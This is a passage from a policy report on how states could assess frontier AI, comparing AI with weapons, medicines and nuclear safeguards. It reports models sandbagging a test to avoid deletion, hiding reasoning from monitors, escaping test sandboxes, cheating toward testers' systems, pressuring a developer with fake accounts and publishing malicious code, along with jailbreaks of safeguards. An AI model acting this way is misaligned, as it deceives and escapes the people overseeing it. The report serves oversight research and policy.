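| Same after approval? | Hardware mostly; software changes | Yes, by rule | Yes | Changes often |
| Agreed measure of danger? | No pass mark for accuracy | Trial results for a stated use | Yes, by weight | No |
| Who holds the information? | Armed forces and manufacturers | The manufacturer, which must submit it | The state and its operators | The developer, which mostly chooses what to share |
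| Crosses borders uninspected? | Seldom | Often, where there is no laboratory | Seldom | Nearly always |
| New versions | Every few years; software sooner | Every few years | None | Every few months |
| Different under test? | No | No | No, but its owner may hide some | Sometimes |

### Products that change after approval

Military software is the closest match for AI products that change after approval, because its developers also keep updating it. Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, want states to build legal reviews into the repeated cycle of developing and buying it.

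The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, has a promising remedy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the FDA's "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use machine learning. The maker and the FDA agree in advance which changes the maker may make alone and which require a new review. For example, a company that sells software for finding lung tumours might be free to retrain it on new scans as long as it still finds 94 percent of the tumours in a fixed test set. If the company wanted the software to read heart scans too, it would have to return to the FDA.

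By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that used AI or machine learning, but none that used generative AI. A tumour detector performs one task, so its maker can specify in advance which changes would be harmless. This would be much harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, because training that makes a model better at repairing software may also make it better at attacking software.

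### No agreed measure of danger

AI again most resembles weapons in that test results are hard to interpret. The reviewer of a targeting system gets an accuracy figure but no agreed minimum, and an AI tester gets scores whose relation to real harm is uncertain. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls better tools for measuring AI safety an urgent need.

Drug regulators are better off than AI regulators because they judge a medicine for a particular disease in particular patients. *Certified Safe* (2024), one of the works that take drug regulation as a model, argues for considering "approval regulation", under which developers of frontier AI would need a regulator's permission. But it also lists groundwork that governments should pursue first. That order makes sense because the FDA can defend a refusal by pointing to trial results that other experts know how to read,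 while an AI regulator with the same legal power would often have only a disputed score.

### Can computing power or model weights stand in for uranium?

Because danger is hard to measure, many researchers prefer to count something physical. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, and most of those also stress its limits. Critics mention its trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the large role of private companies, and the lack of any shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima.

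Computing power is the usual candidate for AI's equivalent of uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three reasons supporters give: outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations a training run uses. The EU's AI Act already relies on such a count, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) considers AI and nuclear weapons "more different than alike" but agrees that both depend on finite physical inputs.

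Supporters also cite the IAEA's record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the agency's combination of inspections, cameras, environmental samples, satellite images and nuclear material accounts makes cheating detectable in practice, and recommends this approach as a model for AI. According to Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, a similar agency would have to know where the biggest data centres are, check that no chips have gone missing and that nobody has carried a model's weights out on a thumb drive, and audit the AI systems in those data centres.

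Some of the tools already exist. Cloud companies record chip use for billing, and Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. Chips that could securely count their own operations would be more useful for a treaty, but no working prototypes exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. They would only have to reveal tampering afterwards, as an IAEA seal does, rather than prevent it.

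The main objection is that a model's danger cannot be judged by the amount of computing power used to train it. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now. But suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train this year could then be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴, a ninth of the EU's threshold.

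Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. A company could train a large model, keep it private, and use its output to train a smaller one to sell, a technique called distillation. It could also split the training into smaller runs. Ansari cites an analysis showing that the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have passed as 58 separate runs of 10²² each. Once a model exists, training it further for a new purpose typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train it originally.

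Chips are also less scarce than weapons material and harder to detect. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no input that can be withheld as easily as plutonium or enriched uranium. Production of the most advanced chips is still highly concentrated, since one company in Taiwan, TSMC, dominates it and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Chips give off no radiation, so smuggled ones are harder to detect than nuclear material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility that malicious actors will look for black-market chips in smaller countries, which may be poorly equipped to notice.

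Model weights are a worse counterpart to nuclear material. Nuclear accountants look for differences between their records and the material on site. If a thief copies a model's weights, the original file is still there, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

The amount of computing power involved can help an agency decide which data centres to watch and which models to examine before release, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is safe. Rost makes a similar distinction. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure the composition of uranium, but they have no equivalent measurement for what an AI system can do.

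Much of this monitoring would also be beyond most states. Uppsala University (2026) found ten clauses in past treaties that forbid interference with a country's own means of surveillance, such as satellites. All ten were in agreements between two parties. It expects individual states to control some of the monitoring of AI computing as well, through power use, chip tracking and cloud services. A state without such means would have to trust what others told it.

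The nuclear comparison can be useful even where it does not hold because, as Hatz argues, it is worth knowing in advance that a policy will not transfer. Judging one tool at a time is also easier than deciding whether AI needs its own IAEA. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) judges 24 of the agency's tools this way.

### Who holds the information, and what crosses the border

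Of the three, medicines are the most like AI in who holds the information, since a private company has most of it in both cases. But a drug company must submit a dossier before it can sell its product, whereas an AI developer can usually decide how much to disclose.

Disclosure rules would fix part of this. Rost gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores, with restrictions, although the court could not check the company's secret method. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, so a trained reviewer could assess it if the company disclosed how it works. But a reviewer with all the weights and training records of an advanced AI system might still be unable to predict what it would do.

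At the border, AI most resembles medicines in a country that has no laboratory to test imports. Officials there can still hold a shipment of syrup at the port while they send a sample abroad. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 810 gigabytes, can be downloaded in under two hours over a one-gigabit connection without passing through a port. If people use a model hosted abroad over the internet, the model never enters the country, so customs officials cannot hold it.

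The exporting country has more control, at least over closed models. According to Telecomlive's *US just treated an AI model like a missile*, the United States in effect extended export controls to a sufficiently capable AI model in June 2026. Such controls may keep a model out of a country, but the importing government does not learn from them whether the models it can get are safe.

### New versions every few months

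Military software is the older product most like AI, but a defence ministry can usually decide when to install an update, whereas an AI company can replace the model behind a service overnight.

Relying on another country's review saves a lot of time by the standards of drug regulation, but perhaps not enough for AI. Under WHO's collaborative registration, countries take a median of 90 days to reach their own decision on a drug. If a country took that long to decide on an AI model, and the developer released a new one every four months, the country would approve each model about a month before its successor came out. If it took two years, as ordinary drug registration often does, it would approve a model that was six generations old.

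### Products that behave differently under test

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for AI reviews, because IAEA inspectors have to allow for deliberate concealment. A government can hide some of its uranium from inspectors, as Iraq did before 1991. With AI, the product itself may behave better when it is inspected, whereas pills, rifles and uranium do not react to being tested.

Bengio and colleagues report that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. According to Apollo Research (2026), developers have reported such remarks from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. In a 2025 experiment described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, OpenAI's o3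 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score.

Counting how often models remark that they are being tested is not a reliable way to measure how often they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that such remarks were about 30 percent more common in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and different phrasing. The count could also fall because models get better at concealing that they recognise a test, which Apollo Research expects of more capable models.

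Testers can also learn less than before from reading a model's reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked how easily monitors could catch AI agents doing something undesirable. Drawing on AISI's tests of unreleased models, they found that many of the properties that make such behaviour detectable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

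*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports from this work that, without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Newer models were also better at following instructions to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

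In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so less than 15 percent of the time. Mythos refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs.

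These results do not show that models routinely deceive their testers. The models were instructed to leave things out or to escape, and AISI gave no figures for how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But the trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, though it relies on indirect measures that the researchers call imperfect.

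A review could understate how often a model acts harmfully if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model takes some harmful action in 10 percent of relevant situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, a reviewer who runs 100 will see about two harmful actions instead of ten. If it recognises 95 percent, the reviewer has about a 61 percent chance of seeing none. Running 1,000 tests would probably reveal about five, but the reviewer would still estimate the rate at about 0.5 percent, a twentieth of the true figure.

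Reviewers therefore need more skill than they would for a product that behaves the same in testing as in use. They have to design tests realistic enough to pass for real work, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and know when to distrust a good score. Some of this requires access to the model's full reasoning or internal workings, which developers do not always share. A technician with free software and a public set of questions can produce a score, but may be unable to tell whether it is meaningful.

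The reviewer also has to contain the model. In one AISI cyber evaluation, a setup mistake made the task impossible. AISI found that the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. After agents in another evaluation acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the test design before most of the work resumed. A small institute might not have the staff to do this.

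Rost argues that inspectors of AI capabilities, unlike inspectors of physical material, must be as capable as the party they inspect. That claim is too strong for tests that find a capability, since a far less capable person can confirm that a model broke into a test computer. It is more convincing for tests that find nothing, where the reviewer has to judge whether the model could not do the task or merely did not.

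### Lessons that survive, and where they would fail

The record of Article 36 suggests that states widely neglect a duty when they lack the capacity to carry it out, though lack of will also plays a part. Something similar may be happening with AI. Rost reports that 14 of the EU's 27 members had not designated a national authority under the AI Act by the deadline, and designating an authority is much easier than staffing it. The lesson would not apply to AI if the duty fell on the few companies that can already test their own models, as it does under several recent laws. Those companies might all comply, even if most governments could not tell whether they had done so honestly.

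A second lesson, from drug regulation, is that a country can rely on another regulator's review if the product is the same and somebody has assessed the reviewer. It is easier to check that the product is the same for open-weight models than for tablets, because a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, shows whether two copies are identical. But if the developer hosts the model, the country relying on the review cannot calculate a checksum and has to take the company's word that nothing has changed. There is also no established system for grading AI institutes as WHO grades drug regulators.

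If one country relied on another's review of an AI model, the review would fail if the model behaved differently for the reviewer than for the public, even if the reviewer were excellent and both countries had an identical file. It could also fail if the country relying on it used the model in a language or with tools that the reviewer had not tried.

Nuclear safeguards show that an agency can match duties to risk by requiring little of states with only small amounts of nuclear material. This works because those states cannot quickly make a weapon. But a state with no data centres can download a powerful model in an afternoon, so AI duties would have to depend more on the model and its use than on what the country owns. For instance, a town library's chatbot could face a lighter review than software that controls a power station.

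Scaling duties in this way would fail if reviewers had to do a full review to establish that a model is safe enough for a light one. Ansari cites work showing that models far below the computing thresholds can still pose significant risks, so reviewers cannot identify low-risk models by size alone.

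## What follows if only a few actors can assess advanced AI?

Only developers, British and American government testers, and a few private evaluators regularly examine leading closed models before release. Everyone else has to rely on their findings, wait for the release or do without a review. Concentrating the work this way saves money and limits who handles dangerous material. But it may also make other states dependent, let interested parties control the verdict, leave some risks untested, spread one mistake around the world and weaken international agreements.

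### Dependence on whoever controls access

A government that can't test a model has to trust somebody else's verdict or decide without one. Whoever controls access to the model can favour allies, make others wait or ask for something in return. The clearest examples in 2026 involved Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited a preview version to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, in a programme called Project Glasswing (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

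On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safety filters. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic could not easily sort the users of a shared online service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

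Dragos and Cisco, two of the companies with the preview, kept it throughout. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost the access that Anthropic had offered it days earlier. The British government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU took its case to the White House because Anthropic could no longer decide who got access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, Michael West Media reported in *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026).

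American users regained access first when the restrictions eased. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Techzine reports that Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

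In September the disputes extended to Britain's AISI, which had tested the Mythos preview in April. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organisations had it, according to a Financial Times story cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no public explanation. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior US official explained the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

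| Date in 2026 | Model | Who had access first | Who went without or had to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | AISI, the US government and other chosen organisations | ENISA |
| Late June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and agencies | Foreign users |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | US testers and approved partners | AISI and ENISA |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | AISI, before release | ENISA, for about a week |
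| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | US authorities | AISI |

Britain regained its access within weeks. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again test the most powerful models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan was "very confident" about the latest models but less so about future ones, and said that a country that relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

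Of the six parts of review capacity, Britain's AISI lacked a legal mandate and therefore secure access. Lack of skill does not explain what happened to Britain. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent", pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

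The EU has such a law, and it is the best counterargument to the fear of dependence. The head of its AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament in May that Anthropic would come under the office's jurisdiction from 2 August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But the Commission has not said whether its new powers secured that access. ENISA may use the model only for defence, and neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration it received. An EU right to access would also be of little use if a US order forbade the company to grant it.

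States can reduce their dependence by using open-weight models, which they can test without permission. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, predicts that restrictions on closed models will push poorer countries further towards open-weight ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, and Latin American countries have announced their own model, Latam-GPT. A state that relies on such models loses little if Washington withholds a closed one, unless the state needs the very best model. But it may still face attacks from people using the closed model it couldn't test.

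The US government also influences which companies can use restricted models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a later CNBC report that the developers' lists of early partners would need government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and described participation as voluntary.

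### Reviewers with a stake in the result

A developer that tests its own model loses money if the result delays the release. Its home government has more reason to worry about accidents, but it may also want the country's companies to win. The US government has mixed these aims openly. Its renamed AI institute, CAISI, is supposed to find dangers in American models, but in 2025 the government also gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (quoted in hey.paris).

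CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show both the effects and the limits of such a conflict. In an early evaluation, CAISI found that several DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". It also warned that the models' security shortcomings and censorship might endanger developers, consumers and US national security. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but still behind the leading American ones.

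CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It combined a suite of benchmarks into one measure of capability, compared the model with the best publicly released American models over time, and estimated that it lagged them by about eight months. The model did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

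A sceptic could accept every test score and still object to some of this. Adoption measures commercial success, not safety, so it is an odd choice for one of a safety reviewer's main findings. A combined measure also depends on how much weight each subject receives. If a model is four months behind in one subject and twelve in another, its lag is eight months with equal weights, six if the first subject counts three times as much as the second, and ten if those weights are reversed. An evaluator who wanted a particular headline could choose the weights to produce it, even with accurate scores. RUSI is sceptical of such estimates in general and calls the data on how far open models lag "proof-challenged".

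There is little sign that the centre did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI, which works for a different government, put the model's lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Cyber skill is only part of what the American centre measured, so the estimates are compatible. The centre also called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. Anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat the tests, which limits how much a biased evaluator could distort the results.

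Conflicts of interest are more worrying in reviews of closed American models, because a foreign government could not repeat the test if an American reviewer were too lenient. RUSI adds that being a trusted partner of the US government may be worth a lot to a developer, so both sides have reasons to stay on good terms.

A government may also be strict with its own country's companies. In June the US government cut off hundreds of millions of users from a leading American company's new flagship model because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow and minor. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had already described the new testing agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China. A government has good reason to take a dangerous model seriously, whoever made it, if it fears attacks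 on its own power stations.

A second reviewer can help even when both reviewers find the same behaviour. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models could tell they were being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that depends on models recognising a test may not. A government that heard from only Anthropic or only AISI might not realise that the question was open.

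### Risks that the reviewers do not test for

Reviewers mostly test for the harms their own governments fear, in languages their staff speak, but many of the people who use the models live in other countries. According to figures Dias cites, India accounts for 16 percent of ChatGPT's visitors and Brazil for 5.8 percent, larger shares than any other country except the United States.

AI risks and concerns differ between regions. In Southeast Asia, fraud by criminal groups is one of the most common AI risks, while Pacific island countries are particularly concerned about AI's environmental effects and respect for indigenous languages and data. Measures of toxic language developed in Western countries may miss the coded words that people elsewhere use to incite hatred. Dias links hate speech and disinformation spread with AI to persecution and armed conflict in Myanmar, Syria, Sudan and Ethiopia.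 Tools for detecting AI-generated images and sound can also work badly on the poor-quality recordings common in developing countries.

The ten-language exercise that Singapore led is still the best evidence that safeguards vary by language. But it covered only two open-weight models, so the differences could be larger or smaller in the closed models that most people use.

A review can miss such a difference even if it includes the language. Suppose a reviewer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, 950 in English and 50 in Kiswahili. The model refuses 98 percent of the English requests and 80 percent of the Kiswahili ones. Its overall refusal rate is 97.1 percent, close to the English rate, although the model is ten times as likely to help with a harmful request in Kiswahili. Even if the reviewer reported the languages separately, 50 requests would be too few to estimate the Kiswahili refusal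 rate precisely.

Weak safeguards in one language may help attackers everywhere, because anyone can use software to translate a request into Kiswahili and the answer back. Reviewers in rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to care about safeguards in languages other than their own.

Another gap arises because the American review process applies only to closed models, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) also reports. Countries that build on Qwen or DeepSeek therefore get no benefit from it unless American testers examine those models separately. RUSI also worries that the attention given to the most advanced models distracts organisations from basic protections, such as secure logins and resistance to phishing, whose absence makes many attacks possible.

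Much of the blind spot problem could be fixed without more actors learning to do the most difficult testing. The few expert reviewers could hire more translators, and local evaluators with modest equipment could test a released model for caste bias or coded hate speech. Dangerous capabilities probably depend less on language than safeguards do. A reviewer working in English can find out whether a model can break into a computer network, and the result matters to Kenya as well. The blind spots are therefore a stronger argument for having local evaluators in many countries than for building a cyber laboratory in each one.

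### Several reviewers, one mistake

A second or third opinion is most useful when the reviewers would make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

Now suppose that half the time they reach one shared verdict because they use the same tests, and the other half they work independently. A shared verdict is wrong as often as one reviewer's, so the chance becomes:

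0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, or 10.4 percent

Out of 1,000 models with the flaw, all three reviewers would clear 104, rather than the eight expected if their reviews were independent. A government that treated the three approvals as independent would be far too confident that a model lacked the flaw.

Hiring more reviewers would hardly help. Ten with the same overlap would still all miss the flaw slightly more than 10 percent of the time, because the extra seven add nothing when everyone shares a verdict. If the original three shared a verdict only a quarter of the time, the chance that all of them miss the flaw would fall to 5.6 percent. Reviewer quality also matters. A single reviewer who missed the flaw 5 percent of the time would do better than the three overlapping reviewers, but much worse than three independent ones.

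Nobody has established how much the errors of real AI reviewers overlap, but the conditions for overlap exist. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, comes with more than 100 ready-made evaluations, and hey.paris reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use it. Using the same software need not cause the same errors, but if testers also use the same questions and marking schemes, a question that fails to reveal a danger will fail for all of them.

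One contractor's mistake can also affect several developers. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links to a report that misconfigurations by the testing company Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's own account describes four cases in which its models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. Although these were failures to contain the models rather than missed flaws, they spread in a similar way because several companies depended on one supplier.

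The testing of Fable 5 is more encouraging. Anthropic reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. But on release day, according to The Stack, AISI's Xander Davies wrote that two testers had developed a narrower one within a few hours of getting access. After two more days of work, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was a separate finding, from Amazon, that alarmed the Commerce Department. Several teams thus tested the same safeguards but differed in what they found and how serious they thought it was.

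Using several independent reviewers can also block more safe models. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10 percent of safe models, independently of one another, and one objection is enough to stop a release, together they will stop about 27 percent of safe models. A government that wants several opinions therefore has to decide in advance what to do when reviewers disagree.

### Pacts that most members cannot check

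Suppose a state is considering a pact whose members promise to hold back any AI model that fails an agreed safety test. If its rival keeps the promise, the state gains four units of security. If the rival cheats, the state loses ten. If the state stays out, its security doesn't change. The state should join only if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above 10/14, or about 71 percent.

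If it could detect 80 percent of cheating early enough to withdraw without loss, its average loss from a cheating rival would fall from ten units to two. It should then join if the chance of compliance is above 2/6, or 33 percent, so the pact can be worthwhile even with a rival it thinks will probably cheat.

A state that can't assess advanced AI also can't tell whether an accusation about a model is fair. If Washington declared that a Chinese model had failed the agreed test, and Beijing denied it, a government that had never tested either country's models would probably side with whichever it already trusted.

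Unequal access in 2026 made it harder to build shared evidence. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published by the London foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, argues that shutting out allied governments and their AI institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a common emergency, such as a financial crash caused by AI. It also predicts that American unpredictability will obstruct international monitoring and information-sharing. This forecast comes from people who favour cooperation, and no existing AI pact provides a good test of it.

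Under other treaties, most members do not need to check compliance themselves. Few of the 183 states with comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreements could inspect a foreign reactor, but they joined because the IAEA could. In the example above, an inspectorate that the state trusted would lower the threshold as much as the state's own testers would.

States with little capacity may even be the most eager for an agreement. In November 2026, 98 countries supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, although fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Russia blocked it for reasons other than a lack of weapons experts. A state with no advanced AI to give up has little to lose from an agreement that others might break. The argument that weak capacity makes states reluctant to agree applies better to states in the middle, which would have to restrain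 their own AI industries but could not check whether the leading countries were doing the same.

### The case for leaving it to a few

In the earlier example, testing one model was budgeted at $650,000 and required ten staff and ten outside specialists. If forty governments each ran the same tests, they would spend $26 million per model and need 400 staff and up to 400 outside specialists, since some could work for more than one government. Most of that work would repeat what others had done. AISI recruited some of its people from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, and forty institutes could not all do that.

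One good review can also protect people whose governments had no part in it. When OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that Britain's AISI had found in GPT-5, users in other countries, such as Brazil, benefited too.

Some test material is dangerous in itself. Reviewers may hold working jailbreaks, models without safeguards, and questions that point to the difficult steps in making a biological weapon. If each organisation holding such material has a 2 percent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of three loses it is about 6 percent. With forty organisations, the chance is about 55 percent. New institutes would probably have weaker security than established ones, so the real difference might be greater.

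Before the EU could test Mythos, Anthropic and ENISA had to agree on how to keep the model secure in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Established reviewers also have security failures, as AISI did in 2026, but a new institute in a poor country would probably have less expert help in fixing them.

Companies may also tell a few trusted advisers more than they would tell many regulators. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. CEPA argues that government institutes can contribute national security information that developers do not have, and warns that competing national standards would burden companies with overlapping tests. A Google Public Policy Fellow wrote the CEPA piece, and Google would be one of the companies affected, but the warning is plausible. A developer that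 had to satisfy forty reviewers might give each very little time.

These are good arguments against building forty copies of AISI, but they depend on the few reviewers serving everyone else. CEPA's article recommends London for independent reviews and quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, calling the institute's partnership with the US government "very robust". In September, however, the US government asked American companies to withhold their new models from AISI. The American process is no substitute, because US reviewers use a classified threshold to choose which models to examine, and other governments never see the findings and so cannot rely on them. Bradley also doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the whole world.

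### If the few reviewers were excellent

Even perfect testing by the British and American testers would not settle how much risk is acceptable. If they never missed a dangerous capability and reported every result accurately, there would be no shared errors to worry about. The blind spots would shrink too if they extended their work to every widely spoken language and to the uses that matter most in other countries. But Dias notes that tolerance for AI risks differs between countries, so a government might reasonably refuse a medical chatbot that Britain would allow or, if its own patients have no doctor to turn to, accept one that Britain would refuse.

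Dependence would remain almost unchanged. The American order in June and the request in September had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's tests. ENISA would still have lost its access, and Britain would still have had to ask for its access to be restored.

The conflict of interest would no longer affect the results, but governments outside the reviewing countries could not check the verdicts, so they could not tell an honest reviewer from a biased one. They would have little more reason than before to accept a finding against their own companies or to trust a pact that depended on such findings. The reviewers could earn some confidence by publishing their methods and inviting foreign testers to watch. For closed models, though, those testers would still need the developer's permission, and perhaps the US government's, to repeat the tests.

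## How could the capacity to assess AI be shared?

Britain's AISI has skilled testers but no right to demand access to a model. The EU's AI Office has that right but few testers, and most governments have neither. A government that wants to borrow review capacity should therefore first work out which of these it lacks, since training its staff won't help much if it can't get access to models.

### Relying on institutes that outsiders have assessed

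A government could base its decision about a model on another country's review, as drug regulators do, once an independent team had checked that the other country's institute does good work. No such system exists for AI institutes. The closest proposals concern private testers. Dias proposes letting national accreditation bodies accredit organisations that test AI, and Brazil's AI bill would let regulators accredit professional assessors.

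A scale for AI institutes could be modeled on WHO's maturity levels. An institute at level 1 could run published tests on open-weight models. At level 2 it could also adapt tests to local languages and check another institute's report. Level 3 would require full reviews of unreleased models for at least one kind of risk, and level 4 would require them for several, along with enough security to keep a model from escaping. Each rating should specify which risks it covers, because an institute that is excellent at cybersecurity may know little about biology.

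Assessors can inspect an institute's procedures fairly easily, but good procedures don't guarantee that it finds dangers. A more direct test would be to plant flaws in open-weight models, for example by training one to write malicious code whenever a request mentions a certain town, and count how many the institute finds. Planting more flaws makes a perfect score less likely to be luck. An institute that has a 30 percent chance of missing each flaw would find all five in a set of five about 17 percent of the time, but all ten in a set of ten only about 3 percent of the time.

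Grading the institutes would be cheap. If five assessors spent four weeks on each institute at $4,000 per assessor per week, and preparing and running the flawed models cost another $100,000, each assessment would cost $180,000. Assessing fifteen institutes every three years would cost $900,000 a year, somewhat more than the $650,000 budgeted earlier for testing a single model in full.

A good grade would not get an institute access to models, though. Britain's AISI would presumably have ranked near the top in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute a copy to test. A government relying on another country's institute also needs to see its report. *AI Safety Institutes* warned in 2024 that information about a model's capabilities is often commercially sensitive and can affect national security. WHO can share its confidential drug assessments with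 national regulators because manufacturers consent, but an AI developer might refuse. A government that buys a lot of AI could make consent a condition of its contracts.

### Pooling staff in a region

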